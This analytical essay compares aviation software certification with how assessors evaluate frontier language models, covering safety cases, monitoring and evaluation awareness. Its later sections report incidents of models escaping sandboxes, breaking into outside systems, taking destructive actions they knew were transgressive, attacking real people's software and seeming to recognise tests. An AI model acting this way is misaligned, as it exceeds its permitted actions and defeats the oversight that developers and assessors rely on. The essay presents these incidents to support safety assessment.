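These gaps matter less if a failure has only minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that a neural network can already meet every objective of the existing standards at level D, including those of the aviation software standard DO-178C.

DO-178C separates high-level requirements, which state what the software should do, such as reporting a runway's position to within a certain distance, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Dmitriev and colleagues propose training the network before the software process begins and then treating the finished network as low-level requirements. At the stricter assurance levels, the applicant would have to trace the low-level requirements and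 show that tests cover them, which nobody can do with a network's parameters. Level D does not require this. The applicant only has to write high-level requirements in ordinary language, test the software against them and control versions, all of which work as well for a network as for other software.

The argument is sound, but it depends on how the applicant classifies the network's parameters. DO-178C has another category for files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables, and the parameters closely resemble them. An applicant who used this category would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the parameters, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for large networks, so they do not use the category. An assessor who disagreed with that choice could reject the same network.

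The requirements for level D are also light for any software, since a minor failure may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations of conventional methods up to level C, including one for a network that classifies runway signs, but consider those methods insufficient above that level. Agogino and colleagues list the evidence that applicants should provide for a trained model, but do not specify how much is enough for a given level of risk.

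### Do assessors need explanations at all?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it reaches its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong.

London's approach suits medicine because researchers can recruit patients similar to those whom doctors will treat, and the relevant failure rates are often high enough to measure. The approach could also work for a runway detector at a low assurance level. At a high assurance level, the permitted failure rates are too low for tests to provide the validation London asks for, so the assessor needs some other source of confidence.

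In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advises developers to build models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that understandable models are usually less accurate. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

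One alternative to neural networks for ACAS Xu partly follows this advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes storing the lookup table as a chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. Engineers can check rules on the chart exactly, such as whether the system ever advises a turn when a slower intruder approaches from behind, without the specialized programs that networks need. A large chart may be no easier for a person to read than a network, but it is easier to verify, which matters more to an assessor.

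Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images, because a single pixel means very little. Rudin describes networks that show similar parts of training images as the reasons for an answer, but an assessor would still have to find out what counts as similar in such a network. Daedalean's design is a compromise that uses opaque networks to produce output people can check.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object to holding machines to a higher standard than people, because human decisions are opaque too. We accept a judge's stated reasons without examining the judge's brain, although the judge may be unaware of some influences on the decision. They think we should ask machines for the same kind of reasons we ask of people. An applicant could add that we don't ask processors for reasons.

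Assessors know things about people that they don't know about networks, which is partly why an examiner can pass a pilot after a few landings. The examiner knows roughly when people start to fail, and a pilot who can find a runway in drizzle can probably find one in light snow, but a network that works in drizzle might fail completely in snow. Pilots also differ from one another, so a second pilot may notice the first one's mistake, whereas two copies of a network will make the same mistake on the same image. An authority can therefore require equally good grounds for relying on a pilot, a chip or a model, and still need more evidence about the model.

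The charge of a double standard is more convincing against a demand to explain the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers can compare the networks' answers with a table and prove that those answers follow certain rules, which is more than an applicant can do for the processor the networks run on. After the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found, an assessor would do better to ask whether the table's advice is safe than to demand an explanation of the networks.

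## Explaining general-purpose models to outside assessors

An assessor of ACAS Xu can ask whether its advice prevents collisions. No single question like that covers a large language model such as Claude or GPT, because the same model may draft a contract for one customer and repair a database for the next. Many customers run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Nobody has written down one intended function for these models or can list the circumstances in which people will use them. Two of the six conditions behind the hardware practices, a written function and a bounded use, are therefore not met even before testing begins.

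Aircraft engineers start a hazard assessment from a list of the aircraft's functions, whereas developers of general-purpose models start from a short list of catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The developers argue that their model is unlikely to cause these harms, and the assessor has to judge whether that holds however people use the model.

### Who the assessors are and what they see

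Language models have no equivalent of a type certificate, and the developer normally decides when to release a model. The best-known public assessor is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to the UK government, it tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. Its access depends on voluntary agreements, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI and two other outside groups tested the next version.

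Private evaluators can get deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four of them in November 2026.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
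| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |

A model is "aligned" if it acts as its developer intends. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of the model saved during training, and may question the engineers. This is far more access than a chip maker gives an avionics company. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

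METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It found that a staff survey, one of the main pieces of evidence, was too small and too coarse to provide much information about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An aviation authority could have made the applicant fix the argument before approving the product, but this model was already in use.

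### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to having an authority. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another, much as applicants for aviation certification may depart from an accepted standard.

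Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a general framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Stating these conditions resembles defining a usage domain for the argument, and an assessor can later check whether any of them has occurred. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

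The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Providers can release a model without the Commission's approval, whereas a new aircraft design needs EASA's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, relates the company's practices to the Code and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. According to the framework, the processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

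Models can cause harm before release, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers. Because of this risk, aviation authorities restrict where experimental aircraft may fly. If regulation begins only at release, the developer decides what limits to place on a model during testing.

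### What developers offer as explanation

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a long document on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Much of it describes behavioural tests, in which researchers give the model a task and record what it does. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. An assessor with access could repeat this measurement, but the result doesn't explain why the model stayed inside the sandbox in the other scenarios.

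Researchers look for the reasons behind a model's behavior in its internal activity, using methods related to circuit-level analysis. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, clearer rules alone may not solve the problem, because the model was not simply unaware of the rules. As with other explanations of this kind, there are doubts about whether this one is faithful to the model's actual reasons.

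Test results and internal analysis do not establish that a model is safe enough without an argument, and developers have begun to write safety cases to provide one. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with an internal review and one by METR.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, announces that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review to advance from each stage to the next.

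| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers training and testing it | Sandboxes and monitoring; no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | Alignment, limits built into the system, and monitoring wherever the model uses tools |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment and limits built into the system |

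OpenAI also evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies belong to the organisation they check, but the reviews can still stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

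### One safety case from top claim to evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in enough detail to follow. The first part covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The top claim is that there is a low risk that a misaligned model will use its access inside an organisation in a way that leads to catastrophe.

Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or operating outside the company's control. It then divides the risk into parts and argues that each is low.

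| Part of the risk | Main reasons for considering it low | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment already seen | The known cases were not catastrophic, and safeguards would probably stop a serious one | 2 and 5 |
| Unknown misalignment across most situations | Earlier models, training experiments and tests suggest that it is very unlikely | 3 and 6 |
| Unknown misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably stop it | 4 and 5 |
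| Harm by a route not on the list | Anthropic considers its analysis of the threats sufficient | 7 |
| Misalignment that somebody caused deliberately | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would want to | 8 |

Claim 5 shows how the argument reaches evidence. For harm that is reversible and comes from use inside Anthropic, the company argues in four steps:

1. A model would probably have to make several harmful attempts.
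2. Many of them would occur where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. The monitoring would probably detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would then probably act in time to prevent a catastrophe.

An appendix describes the monitoring and how Anthropic evaluated it, as well as sandboxes and code reviews. At this level, an assessor has something to inspect. For step 3, the assessor could plant examples of bad behaviour in the records and count how many the monitors catch.

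Suppose that 80 per cent of attempts occur where there is monitoring, and that the monitors detect 30 per cent of those. Each attempt then has a 24 per cent chance of detection. If a model makes 20 attempts, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is

(1 − 0.24)²⁰ ≈ 0.004.

Even a mediocre monitor would almost certainly detect at least one of the 20 attempts. As with the landing aid's monitor, this assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If all 20 attempts are of a kind that the monitor cannot detect, it will miss them all.

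Most of the case also depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Anthropic repeatedly treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that none occurred, which is reasonable only if it would have detected any that did. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, reports stronger covert capabilities than in earlier Claude models on several tests. Anthropic believes that performance on its new tests is still low enough to support the claim. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Claim 1 may have been true in August, but it needs new evidence for each new model.

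Claim 7 is weaker still. It is the same kind of claim as an applicant's statement that it has found every interference channel in a processor. The applicant can at least run the finished software on the chip and look for unexplained delays, whereas nobody can test every way a model might cause a catastrophe.

"Low" is also a judgement, with no agreed number to define it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. His point about thresholds is fair, because a developer that states beforehand which result would change its mind gives assessors a commitment they can check.

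### When a model suspects a test

Assessors have the most trouble with the condition that a model's behaviour in tests must match its behaviour in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

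The 96 per cent figure means that an assessor cannot assume the model treated this test as ordinary work. If the model behaved well, the score alone does not show whether it did so because it is well aligned or because it suspected a test.

The figure doesn't show that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. A model may consider the possibility of a test without concluding that it is in one, and even that conclusion may not change how it acts. The figure also comes from one test, so an assessor would need the same measurement for ordinary work to know whether the model can tell tests from use. If the model also raised the possibility in 90 per cent of real tasks, raising it would hardly distinguish tests from use, whereas a rate of 2 per cent would mean that the model could recognise tests quite well.

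In Anthropic's own measurement, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 per cent figure measures something different from AISI's 96 per cent, so the gap between them means little. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

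To check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, researchers can find the internal activity associated with that suspicion, suppress it and run the test again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes this approach for an earlier model. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 of 1,000 tests. If suppression raises the number to 12, suspicion probably made little difference, but if the number rises to 80, the original test greatly understated the bad behavior. Researchers would also have to suppress some unrelated activity for comparison, since any interference inside a model can change what it does.

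Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on the software of real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

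A model that mistakes real use for a test can therefore be dangerous. Later models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved them or they had detected the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Measurements on the road settled a similar question about Volkswagen's cars, and the equivalent for a model is to monitor its real work.

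OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is direct evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use if they resemble that use closely, but OpenAI could build these tests only after some failures had happened.

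### Service records of models that change every few months

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 by early September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A processor may stay on sale for a decade, which gives its users time to build a service record. Users of a popular model build one much faster. If customers gave one version five million tasks a day for 60 days without a serious incident, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of serious incidents would be one in 100 million tasks.

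As with phones and chips, those tasks count only if they resemble the intended use and somebody would have noticed a failure. A deleted database is easy to notice, but a subtle flaw in a safety experiment may never be found. An organisation that gives an agent access to its payroll can learn little from millions of requests to summarise emails.

A model's track record also starts over with each new version. In the sandbox test, the share of scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files fell from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The model improved on this test, but the changes were so large that nobody could have predicted the newest version's behaviour from the first one's record, and another update could just as easily make it worse.

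According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its 2025 trial report that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. Claim 3 in the August 2026 case also relies partly on experience with earlier models. This reasoning is similar to combining the hours recorded for two versions of a chip, and needs the same justification. It is least convincing when a new model is much more capable, because new abilities are one of the differences that matter.

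Service experience can still count against a model. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and in a later system card attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. One serious failure can refute an assumption about a whole family of models, even though a clean record supports only the version it came from.

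### Limiting tools and permissions

Nobody can define a usage domain for a general-purpose model by listing the requests it may receive. A developer or customer can instead use ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default when it runs in a sandbox on a user's computer. *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI manages for its own staff, in which the agent can reach approved destinations, needs permission for unknown ones and cannot reach blocked ones. OpenAI also logs how often the sandbox blocks a request.

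Such limits make a hazard assessment possible again. Suppose an airline uses a model to help mechanics. If the model can read the maintenance manuals and draft work orders, but only a mechanic can approve them, the worst direct result is that a mechanic approves a wrong draft. The airline can assess how likely that is and what it would lead to. If the model can also order parts and sign off repairs, the airline has many more possible failures to assess.

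One model can also have several usage domains. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The boundary between them is less firm than a network limit because it depends on another trained model to identify dangerous requests. It can also change between versions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but an assessor who approved the old boundary would have to examine the new one.

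Safety limits on a model work only while they are in force. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September a configuration fault gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A regular automatic check that every filter is running would take little effort, and would be a counterpart to the protection of a processor's critical settings under COTS-8.

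An agent trained to finish long tasks may look for another route when a setting blocks it, which a processor does not do. The agent's limits therefore have to withstand sustained attempts to get past them, not just accidents. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. This is a sensible test, but it has to be repeated whenever a stronger model arrives.

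Even perfectly enforced limits on a model's tools do not prevent all harm. An agent with permission to edit a program can introduce a mistake, and a chatbot with no tools can give bad medical advice. Permissions could fully replace understanding the model only if the developer removed most of what makes it general-purpose.

### The case for and against borrowing from certification

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases, a practice borrowed from certification, an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It thought them hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aviation's target failure rates also rest on decades of accidents, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The Nimrod's safety case showed that a thick document can reassure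 people who have stopped looking for faults. The numbered claims in Anthropic's case could likewise reassure a reader who doesn't notice how many of them depend on the first.

But a critic can use the same numbering to find that dependence. METR could object to a survey because Anthropic had stated what the survey was supposed to prove. An assessor given only a table of test scores would first have to guess the argument. So a poor safety case is still useful if someone independent reads it and the developer has to respond. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so.

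Certification works in large part because regulators can refuse approval, and adopting its documents alone would not give assessors that authority. Volkswagen gave a truthful account only when regulators would not approve its next models without one. AISI has no such power and can lose access if a developer decides not to submit a model. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and supports Californian bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. A law could give assessors a right to the evidence and time to examine it before release, but it could not establish how much evidence is enough. Aviation authorities have yet to settle that question even for the runway detector, which is much simpler.
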